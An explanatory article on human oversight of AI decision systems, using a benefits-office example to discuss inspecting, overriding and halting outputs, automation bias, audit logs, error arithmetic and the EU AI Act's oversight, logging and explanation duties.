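# Human oversight of AI in practice: inspecting, challenging, correcting, overriding, deleting and halting what AI systems do

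## What an overseer must be able to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring what an AI system produces or does, and intervening in it, to reduce harm. Welfare offices, hospitals, insurers and software companies rely on it, and some laws require it, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. How well it works depends largely on what the overseer can do. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that a company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the same operator to make sure the machine is doing it well. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, quotes her in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve the outcome.

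### Six capacities

Suppose a city's benefits office uses an AI system to read housing benefit applications and draft the replies. One draft refuses a woman's application because the system mistook a single insurance payout for monthly pay and concluded that her income was too high. A caseworker opens the draft. What happens next depends on whether he, his superiors and the applicant can inspect, challenge, correct, override, delete and halt what the system does.

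Inspecting means finding out what the system did and on what grounds. The caseworker can't do this from the letter alone, because a wrong income looks like any other number. He needs a screen that shows the draft beside the bank statement behind the figure and the rule the system applied. He also needs permission to open the file, enough knowledge of benefit law to see that a payout is not a wage, and time, which offices tend to limit. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found that approach ineffective and frustrating.

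Challenging an output means disputing it and making someone reconsider it. The caseworker can take his doubts to a senior colleague, but the ability to challenge matters most to the applicant, who sees only the letter. She needs reasons specific to her case (such as "your monthly income is 3,100 euros" rather than "you do not meet the criteria"), enough knowledge of the rules to answer them, a deadline she can meet and an address where she can send evidence. Whoever reviews that evidence must have the power to change the result. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarizing draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists similar requirements: an explanation of the particular decision, a chance to make representations, and a reviewer with authority, competence and discretion. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the regulator describes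 the country's new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

Correcting means fixing the error and leaving the rest unchanged. To do this, the caseworker needs to know which figure is wrong and what it should be, and he needs the time and authority to edit both the income record and the letter. If he can change only the letter, next month's draft will repeat the mistake.

Overriding means replacing the system's result with one's own decision. The caseworker can do this without knowing where the system went wrong, as long as he knows the rules well enough to judge the application himself and has had time to do so. He needs a button or form that records his decision and, above all, authority that he can use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers had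 the formal right to change the category, but as EDPS recounts, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above.

Deleting means removing what the system has produced, including the draft, the false income entry and any copies already sent to other departments, such as the one that collects debts. To erase all of these, preferably before anyone acts on them, the office needs a list of where the copies are, permission to delete them and a tool that can reach them. The office also needs to judge what to keep, since the applicant's appeal may depend on a letter that the office would like to delete because it is embarrassing.

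Halting means stopping the system itself. If the system regularly misreads payouts, two hundred more wrong letters may be waiting in the queue, and correcting one will not help the other applicants. The caseworker sees one file at a time, so he needs some view of the others. He also needs a stop control that works before the next batch goes out, and he has to know what happens to applications while the system is stopped. He must also be sure that he will not lose his job for stopping it. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause the entire system without risk of reprisal.

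### In the loop, on the loop, and in name only

The office can hold every letter until its caseworker approves it, which puts him in the loop, meaning that the system cannot complete the step until a person acts. Or it can send every letter at six in the evening unless he stops it, which puts him on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. They note that an older and influential scale of automation put the two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if a chance to veto were only slightly more automated than a duty to approve. But the two have opposite defaults if the caseworker falls ill and nobody replaces him, since no letters go out if his approval is required and all of them go out if it isn't.

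It also matters when an overseer sees a decision. Someone who reads the week's letters on Friday can adjust the system for next week, but is too late to stop the refusal the applicant received on Tuesday. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a further position, "over the loop", for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance. Their work may be useful even if they never handle individual letters.

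None of these positions guarantees oversight. Oversight is nominal when a person is present or signs but lacks the information, time, authority or tools to change the result. A caseworker with 15 seconds per letter and an "approve" button is in the loop but provides only nominal oversight. Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role. In their view, a person whose click the process requires is part of that process, and if he also supervises it, he has a second job that can conflict with the first. This seems a little harsh on a caseworker who reads every file carefully before clicking, though they would presumably answer that he is doing both jobs well. Their argument does hold against the common practice of counting approvals as evidence of oversight.

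Lawmakers have begun to make the same distinction. In the part of UK data protection law that governs law enforcement, the provisions headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a signature alone does not take a decision out of that category. The provisions have been fully in force in their amended form since February 2026. The ICO, the UK regulator, refers in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) to evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

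### Conditions for the person, layers for the organization

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions that a person must meet to do this reliably, and argue that meeting all four is enough.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this test, and so does a workplace that ignores the person's objections by default. They call such things pseudo-options.
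- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this. So does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that outweighs the wish.

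Of these, fitting intentions are the easiest to overlook, because an office can satisfy the other three and still fail. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with what welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two disagreed. According to EDPS, staff could in theory override a notice and understood enough to do so, but management set volume targets, and many staff processed notices without a proper review. EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

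Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also, together, exactly what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, a manager who takes away the caseworker's power to override also removes the grounds for blaming the caseworker, even if the caseworker signed the decision. People in that position appear to feel something similar. In the drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

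The four conditions do not specify how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different things, but it means that the list gives auditors no threshold to check against. The conditions also describe one person, and few organizations could give one person everything they require. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the work. Its framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists, has three layers of oversight.

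In the real-time layer, someone, here the caseworker, watches individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people look at many outputs together and change the system or the work around it. For example, an analyst notices that refusals for excess income have doubled since the last software update and has the income reader repaired. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces the law and contracts, for instance by ordering changes when letters omit the reasons that applicants are entitled to. One person may have a role in more than one layer.

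The caseworker's inability to halt the system need not be a defect, provided that somebody else can halt it and hears from him in time. Oversight then depends heavily on communication between the layers, which can fail in either direction. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors wrote feedback every week, but the lecturer wanted to establish its quality first, and the team used it only once to update the assistant. The tutors never became sure that their interventions mattered, even after the researchers improved the interface. The researchers blamed the oversight arrangement, which did not show the tutors what their feedback changed.

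For each layer, Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring and intervening into simpler questions. Monitoring depends on whether the relevant cue is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether he interprets it correctly. Intervening depends on whether he is able to act and whether the action is feasible at that moment. In the benefits office, the cue is one line of a bank statement. The line may be missing from the screen, or the overseer may overlook it or mistake it for a salary. Each failure has its own remedy, and more training would fix only some of them.

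### Automation bias, records and tools

A caseworker with every advantage may still approve the AI's draft letter when the bank statement open on his screen contradicts it. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with systems that work well, because attending to something else is then rational, and months without a bad consequence can make people careless. Reviewers who have already seen the system's answer also tend to notice the facts that fit it. One countermeasure is to withhold the answer until they have formed their own view, although research on the related approach of making people think for themselves first has found that they like such systems less. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many harmless approval requests, is a related problem with a different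 cause.

Reviewers cannot easily tell whether they have grown careless, so an organization needs to audit decisions with logs, samples and tests that show what the system did, what the reviewer saw and what the reviewer changed. The EDPS recommends logging decisions, recording and analysing every override, and auditing a fixed share of the logs, such as 10%. The sample should include different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. The checklist also proposes occasionally inserting invented anomalies into the work, where this harms nobody, and measuring how quickly and accurately operators respond.

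Content management functions help an overseer repair what an AI system has produced or altered. These functions are version history, version comparison, restoring, removal and access rights. If the office stores the AI draft, the caseworker's edit and the sent letter as separate versions, a comparison will show in seconds that the caseworker changed the income figure. If the system has overwritten the applicant's record, someone can restore the old one. Without a version history, a right to correct the record may be of little use, because nobody can establish what it contained before.

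### Counting the errors that escape

With such records an office can put numbers on its oversight. Let *N* be the number of outputs and *e* the share of them that are wrong. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices, and *a* the probability that someone acts on a detected error and puts it right. An error is caught only if both things happen, which has probability *d·a*. The number of escaped errors, meaning wrong outputs that take effect despite human review, is therefore

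*N · e · (1 − d · a)*.

If 4% of 1,000 letters are wrong, and the caseworker notices half of the 40 errors and acts on 80% of those, he corrects 16 and 24 go uncorrected. Up to a point, noticing more errors can make up for having less authority to act on them, and vice versa. If he could act on every error he noticed, 20 would still go uncorrected. If his manager forbids overrides, all 40 go uncorrected, however many he notices.

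Reviewers also spoil good work. Suppose that he wrongly overrides 2% of the 960 correct drafts.

| AI draft | Number | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Correct | 960 | 941 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 957 | 43 |

The review raises the number of wrong letters from 40 to 43. It may still be worthwhile if the errors the reviewer removes are worse than those he adds, for example if he prevents wrongful refusals but introduces wrongful awards. His override rate, the share of outputs he rejects or changes, is 3.5%. This looks reassuringly close to the system's true error rate of 4%, but more than half of his overrides were mistakes. Because the override rate only measures how often he intervenes, the office has to have a second person re-examine a sample of the letters he changed and of those he let pass to learn whether his decisions were right.

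Noticing an error and acting on it are different events, which is why *d* and *a* are kept separate. A recent experiment measured something close to both. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, from 1 to 5, first on their own. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. Without telling them, the researchers had falsified some of the AI scores by at least two points, leaving 26 usable planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors, meaning they marked clear disagreement, and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. But they revised only 21% of their 312 ratings on the falsified items, hardly more than the 17% they revised where the AI score was sound.

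The 44% can be read as *d*, but the 21% is not a sign that the experts were timid. They could revise only their own earlier scores, which they had given before seeing the AI's, so an expert who spotted a false AI score was right to leave her own rating alone. The study therefore shows that detecting an error and revising a score don't always go together, but it doesn't estimate how often people let an error through after noticing it. The Polish job centres are better evidence on that question, though nobody there planted errors and counted how many got through.

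The rate of false alarms suggests another reason people may hesitate to act. At the experts' rates, a caseworker reviewing the 1,000 letters would catch 44% of the 40 errors, or about 18, and wrongly doubt 10% of the 960 correct drafts, or 96. Fewer than one in six of his doubts would be sound. Overriding every draft he doubts would therefore be reckless, but ignoring all his doubts would defeat the purpose of oversight. He needs time to take a second, closer look at the drafts he doubts.

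### When a check is worth its cost

Staff could spend that time on other work, so an office has to decide which outputs to check. If a check reliably catches the error, it is worthwhile when the error rate multiplied by the time lost to an escaped error exceeds the time the check takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a worked case in which an AI reviewer checks short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27, and an error that reaches the client results in ten hours (600 minutes) of lost time. Dividing 27 by 600 gives a break-even error rate of 4.5%. At 5%, the expected loss is 30 minutes per brief, so checking is worthwhile. At 4%, the rate in the benefits office, the expected loss is 24 minutes, so a full check takes slightly more time than it saves.

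Lijo wrote these figures into the AI reviewer's instructions rather than measuring them in people. The full check also caught every planted error, which human checks seldom do. If a check removes only a share *d·a* of the errors, we must divide the break-even error rate by that share. For a caseworker who removes 40% of them, the same 27 minutes are worth spending only when the error rate is above 11.25%, and that threshold rises further if he also spoils correct letters. Poor oversight therefore returns less for the time spent, and an office that gives its reviewers too little information may conclude, correctly by its own figures, that reviewing is a waste of time.

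Applying the rule also requires knowing the error rate. In one part of Lijo's experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the AI reviewer was given the true rate, no errors got through. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This result is not directly about people, but a caseworker whose supplier has assured him of 97% accuracy has the same reason to check less. Before an office can justify checking less, it has to audit enough drafts to estimate the true rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%, it needs about 67 audited drafts in a row without an error.

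The office pays for the caseworker's time, while the applicant suffers the harm of a wrongful refusal, which may include missed rent. If the office counts only its own costs, a missed error looks minor and almost no check seems worth making. If it also counts the applicant's losses, refusals deserve much more checking than awards, and refusals based on an unusual payment deserve the most. Directing checks this way helps more than spreading them evenly, but it does not make a bad system acceptable. Under the break-even rule alone, a higher error rate is simply a reason to check more. According to EDPS, however, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should not be used until someone has fixed it.

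## The EU AI Act's oversight duties

If the benefits office were in the European Union (EU), its letter-drafting system would fall under the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must already pass an outside safety assessment under EU law. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the courts, and includes judging who is eligible for essential public benefits.

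High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Article 14 directs oversight especially at the risks that persist despite the other requirements. At least on paper, a provider therefore can't rely on a caseworker to catch errors instead of supplying an accurate income reader.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the delay for a general pause in European AI regulation.

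### The five points of Article 14

Article 14 mainly governs how AI systems are designed. It binds the provider (the company that develops a system and places it on the market) and covers what the deployer (the organization that uses the system) receives. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave room for argument about each of them.

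Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The provider of the income reader would have to tell the office, for instance, that the software handles one-off payments badly. This information helps overseers inspect the system in general more than a particular letter, and it is of little use without training. The EDPS cites a tool that courts in the Basque Country have used since 2010 to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often didn't know how to interpret its scores or how much weight to give them, and some followed them uncritically.

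Under point (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. This is a modest requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still have it. A warning at the top of the caseworker's screen would arguably satisfy the wording, but he would probably stop noticing it within a week. The EDPS rejects the assumption that automation leaves human judgment unchanged. In Durham, England, police officers had the final say on whether a suspect went to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the risk category assigned by an algorithm. The EDPS recommends that when operators rely this heavily on a system, the deployer should treat it as if it were deciding alone.

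Point (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. An explanation beside the draft letter might help the caseworker, but it might also mislead him. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with a machine's recommendation and an explanation. They chose significantly less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to follow. "Income above the limit: 3,100 euros" is also limited but easy to follow, and it gives the caseworker no reason to ask where the figure came from.

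Under point (d), an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The caseworker disregards a draft if he puts it aside and works from the file, overrides it if he replaces the refusal with an award, and reverses it if he withdraws a refusal that has already taken effect. Reversing comes closest to correction, but it may leave the false income figure in the record. The power is also of little use to people who aren't authorized to use it. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

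Finally, point (e) requires that overseers can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". Article 14 does not define a safe state, and it isn't obvious what one would be for the benefits office. Stopping every letter prevents wrongful refusals but also delays awards to people who need the money for rent. A safer arrangement, which has to be designed before an emergency, would hold back the refusals, continue existing payments and send urgent applications to staff.

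A stop button also helps only if a person knows when to press it. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it encounters an unusual case, because many systems cannot detect when a case is beyond their abilities. In its example, a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared.

### Challenge and deletion

Article 14 is about the overseer, so it gives nothing directly to the woman who received the refusal. Her main right, described on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, is to demand a clear explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects her and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The office must tell her what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

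This might be enough for her to discover that the office mistook an insurance payout for wages, but Article 86 does not oblige anyone to reconsider the refusal. For that she needs the ordinary appeals procedure or another law. The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because data protection law already contains an equivalent one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

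The Act's provision for deletion is weaker still. The deployer's duties on the European Commission's *Article 26* page require it in one narrow case. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect generally need authorization from a court or a similar authority. If it refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. No comparable duty covers a false income entry that has reached the debt collection department, so the applicant would have to rely on the rights to correction and erasure in data protection law.

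| Capacity | Where the AI Act provides for it | What is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Article 14, points (a) and (c) | No express duty to show the evidence behind a single output |
| Challenge | Article 86 (explanation for the affected person) | No right to a new decision |
| Correct | Article 14, point (d), through "reverse" | No express duty to let staff repair part of an output or a stored record |
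| Override | Article 14, point (d) | Works only if the deployer gives staff real authority |
| Delete | Article 26(10), for certain police searches | No general power |
| Halt | Article 14, point (e); Article 26(5) | No definition of a safe state |

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained.

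How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But some false matches are harder than others. Say that a quarter of them show close lookalikes, which a reviewer confirms 68% of the time, and that he confirms only 4% of the rest. His average is still 20%. The probability that both reviewers confirm a false match is now

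0.25 × 0.68² + 0.75 × 0.04² ≈ 0.117,

or nearly 12%, about three times the figure for independent errors. This happens even if the two never speak to each other, since the same lookalike deceives them both. The second check also has a price. If each reviewer rejects 10% of correct matches, requiring both to agree loses 19% of them.

Two reviewers may do worse if they talk to each other. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential arrangement, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided, so the first judgment can't influence the second. The Act's phrase "separately verified" seems to favour the parallel arrangement, though a deployer could perhaps argue that a second officer who reads the first officer's note and then looks at the photographs has verified the match separately.

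### What the provider builds and the deployer supplies

Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as an override button. The provider can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a senior caseworker reads every refusal based on an unusual payment. In both cases the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on sale.

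Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system, but remains free to organize its own staff. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. This duty to halt the system falls on the institution and adds to the means of halting it that Article 14 gives the individual overseer. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a system to make or assist decisions about them.

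The division is sensible, because a software company can't tell a city how many letters a caseworker should review in an hour. But both parties can do what seems to be their share and still leave the reviewer too little time. For example, the provider might deliver a working override button and a manual, while the office appoints a trained caseworker, gives him written authority and expects him to review 200 letters a day. Article 26 does not mention time, so a court would have to read a requirement for enough time into the word "support". The article also does not mention the reviewer's intentions, the condition that failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

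The EDPS is more concrete about training, and recommends showing operators a sample of cases in which the system failed, since research has found that direct experience of failures during training can reduce automation bias. It also recommends telling operators which kind of error to watch for, which in the benefits office would presumably be wrongful refusal. The provider may be the only party that knows enough about past failures to supply the examples, so good training by the deployer may depend on the provider being open about them.

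An organization can also become a provider without intending to. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report gives the example of a company using a general-purpose AI tool to build an agent that sifts job applications. If the benefits office had built its letter drafter from a general chatbot, it would probably have to meet both sets of duties, including designing its own stop button.

### What a log must hold

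If a court asks six months after the refusal whether anyone really reviewed it, the office's answer will depend on what it recorded. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

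For most systems, the article does not expressly require a record of who reviewed an output or what they did. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

Under Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer. An appeal can easily take longer than six months, so an office that deletes its logs as soon as the minimum has passed may destroy both sides' evidence. It would also have trouble arguing that six months suits a system whose decisions people can still contest after that.

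The duty to keep logs also covers only what the AI system generates. If the caseworker copies the draft into a word processor and edits it there, the AI system's log will contain the draft but not his edits.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing what it looked like at the moment of decision. When a clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation, for example, the post calls for a record of what the clinician saw, the confidence score, the model version and the context. The privacy association IAPP adds to this list a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and how to escalate. It says companies tend to offer an organizational chart instead.

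For someone to reconstruct the decision on the housing benefit application, the records would have to hold:

- the times at which the system produced the draft, the caseworker opened it, and he made his decision;
- the data the system used, including the bank statement as it stood on that day;
- the output as it appeared on his screen, with any confidence score, explanation or warning;
- the versions of the model and of the benefit rules it applied;
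- his name, role and authority, and the options that the screen offered him;
- the documents he opened besides the draft;
- his decision, his reasons, and the text before and after his changes;
- what happened next, such as when the letter went out, whether he escalated the case and whether anyone later reversed the decision.

Most of this goes beyond what the Act spells out, but each item answers a question that the others leave open. A record reading "approved, 10:42" doesn't show whether he reviewed the draft carefully, or at all. If the log also shows that he opened the draft at 10:41 and never opened the bank statement, the court knows that he didn't check the income. If it shows that he opened the statement, flagged the payout and had no override option, the fault lies with the office.

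Such a log also carries risks because it records an employee's work minute by minute, alongside another person's financial information. If a manager uses it to rank caseworkers by speed, they will start rushing again, which is the problem the log is meant to expose. Access rights therefore need as much thought as the choice of fields to record.

### Adding a person does not lower the risk class

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), a provider cannot avoid these duties by promising that a human will always decide. Human involvement "has no effect" on a system's classification, which depends on its intended purpose, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The Commission reads the law as requiring oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also be a reason to take a system out of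 that class.

The Act exempts systems on the Annex III list from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a finished human activity, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or do preparatory work. Systems that profile people are not eligible. The type of human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory or procedural, but a provider can't declare a system low-risk just by adding a reviewer. In Data Protection Report's summary of the hiring examples, software that extracts data from CVs can qualify for the exemption, while software that ranks candidates is high-risk.

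Under the draft, suppliers also cannot avoid the oversight duties simply by splitting a system into parts. Suppose the benefits office's supplier splits its product into an income reader, a rule checker and a letter writer, and calls the income reader preparatory. The European Commission would treat the three as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision on an individual. The draft applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions.

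Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies an incentive to show that a person took part. Under the AI Act, as the Commission reads it, involving a person brings no exemption, so companies have one less reason to hire someone to approve outputs without reviewing them.

The reading is not final. The European Commission took comments until 23 June 2026, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable for adoption. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, including oversight.

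The draft also describes a transitional rule, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026 that matches the old timetable. A high-risk system already in use before then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An applicant for housing benefit may therefore wait beyond the main deadline of December 2027 for these protections.

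Much of the practical detail will come from technical standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for human oversight and logging, among other subjects. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow the standard can presume they meet the corresponding requirement. Neither human oversight nor logging has a finished standard that providers can rely on in this way.

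The German edition of the draft on oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, and has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on reaching a safe state. Other clauses cover reaction time, overloaded overseers, and situations where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. For biometric identification, it has a clause on keeping reviewers independent, since their independence is the weak point in the calculation above.

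The matching draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has published its own recommendations on human oversight and intends to update them as the standards develop.

### Checklists and experiments

Even with a standard, auditors need a way to find out whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist based on Article 14, with items such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received adequate training". At the other, a researcher runs an experiment, watching overseers at work and measuring whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

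The checklist is easy to apply and catches plain omissions such as a missing button. But the Polish job centres could have ticked the box for a formal power to override, and a trained caseworker who had only 15 seconds per letter would pass most items. A longer list would not solve this, because an auditor could always add more requirements for skills, working hours and screen layouts. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company can justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

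The experiment measures the right thing, but at a price. Suppose that an auditor wants to know the caseworker's detection rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the rate is near one half, this takes about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

wrong letters. At an error rate of 4%, the auditor needs 2,400 letters to find that many, and somebody has to re-examine all of them to learn which are wrong. Planting errors makes the test much shorter, though reviewers may behave differently when errors are more common than usual. The result holds for this caseworker, this version of the software and this workload. After an update the office may have to start again, and no one has settled how large an update must be. Small companies may be unable to pay for any of it.

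Neither method works well when nobody agrees on the right answer. A refusal based on a misread payout is clearly wrong, but fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss cases where the checklist gives a clear but false result. It would be better to run an experiment when the stakes of the decision are high or the override rate looks suspiciously low. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. This could mean that the system is good or that the officers are passive, so it is a reason to test further.

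The study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals mentioned earlier, by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service. The participants worked in Italy and Germany. According to the EDPS, some made their decisions without AI and others received AI recommendations. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias. The group without AI is valuable because people discriminate too, and overseers can only be expected to remove a machine's bias if they do not share it. The researchers also held interviews and workshops to find out why people decided as they did.

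Participants did not favour the fair system's advice over the unfair system's, so their rejections were no better than random ones at filtering out discrimination. If they had rejected 30% of the recommendations from each system, an auditor looking only at the override rate would still have seen active, independent reviewers.

Equal rates are weaker evidence the more often the two systems agree about candidates. If a biased system gave different advice in one case out of ten, overseers who rejected all of those recommendations and 30% of the others would have an overall rejection rate of 37%, just seven points higher than if they had rejected 30% of all recommendations.

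The participants tended to favour their company over fairness, even when the company had not stated its interests explicitly, and this finding is harder to discount. More of the competence and authority that Article 26 requires would not correct this tendency, and might even help a loan officer pursue the bank's interests more efficiently.

### Green's objection

Results like these support an older argument against oversight rules in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that they have two flaws. The first is that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies require, because they defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and depart from it when it is right. The second is that the reassurance the policies offer does harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty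 or controversial algorithm, point to the human who supervises it, and leave the algorithm's problems unfixed. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker is blamed.

The EDPS likewise rejects treating human oversight as a safety net for defective systems. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. The provider assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to dispute its advice. The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a human and a machine together will outperform either one alone, because the combination can be as slow as the human and as rigid as the machine.

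Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision would first have to justify using one, and show with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would shift the burden of proof from the caseworker to the office, which would have to show beforehand that a caseworker can find the faults in its letters.

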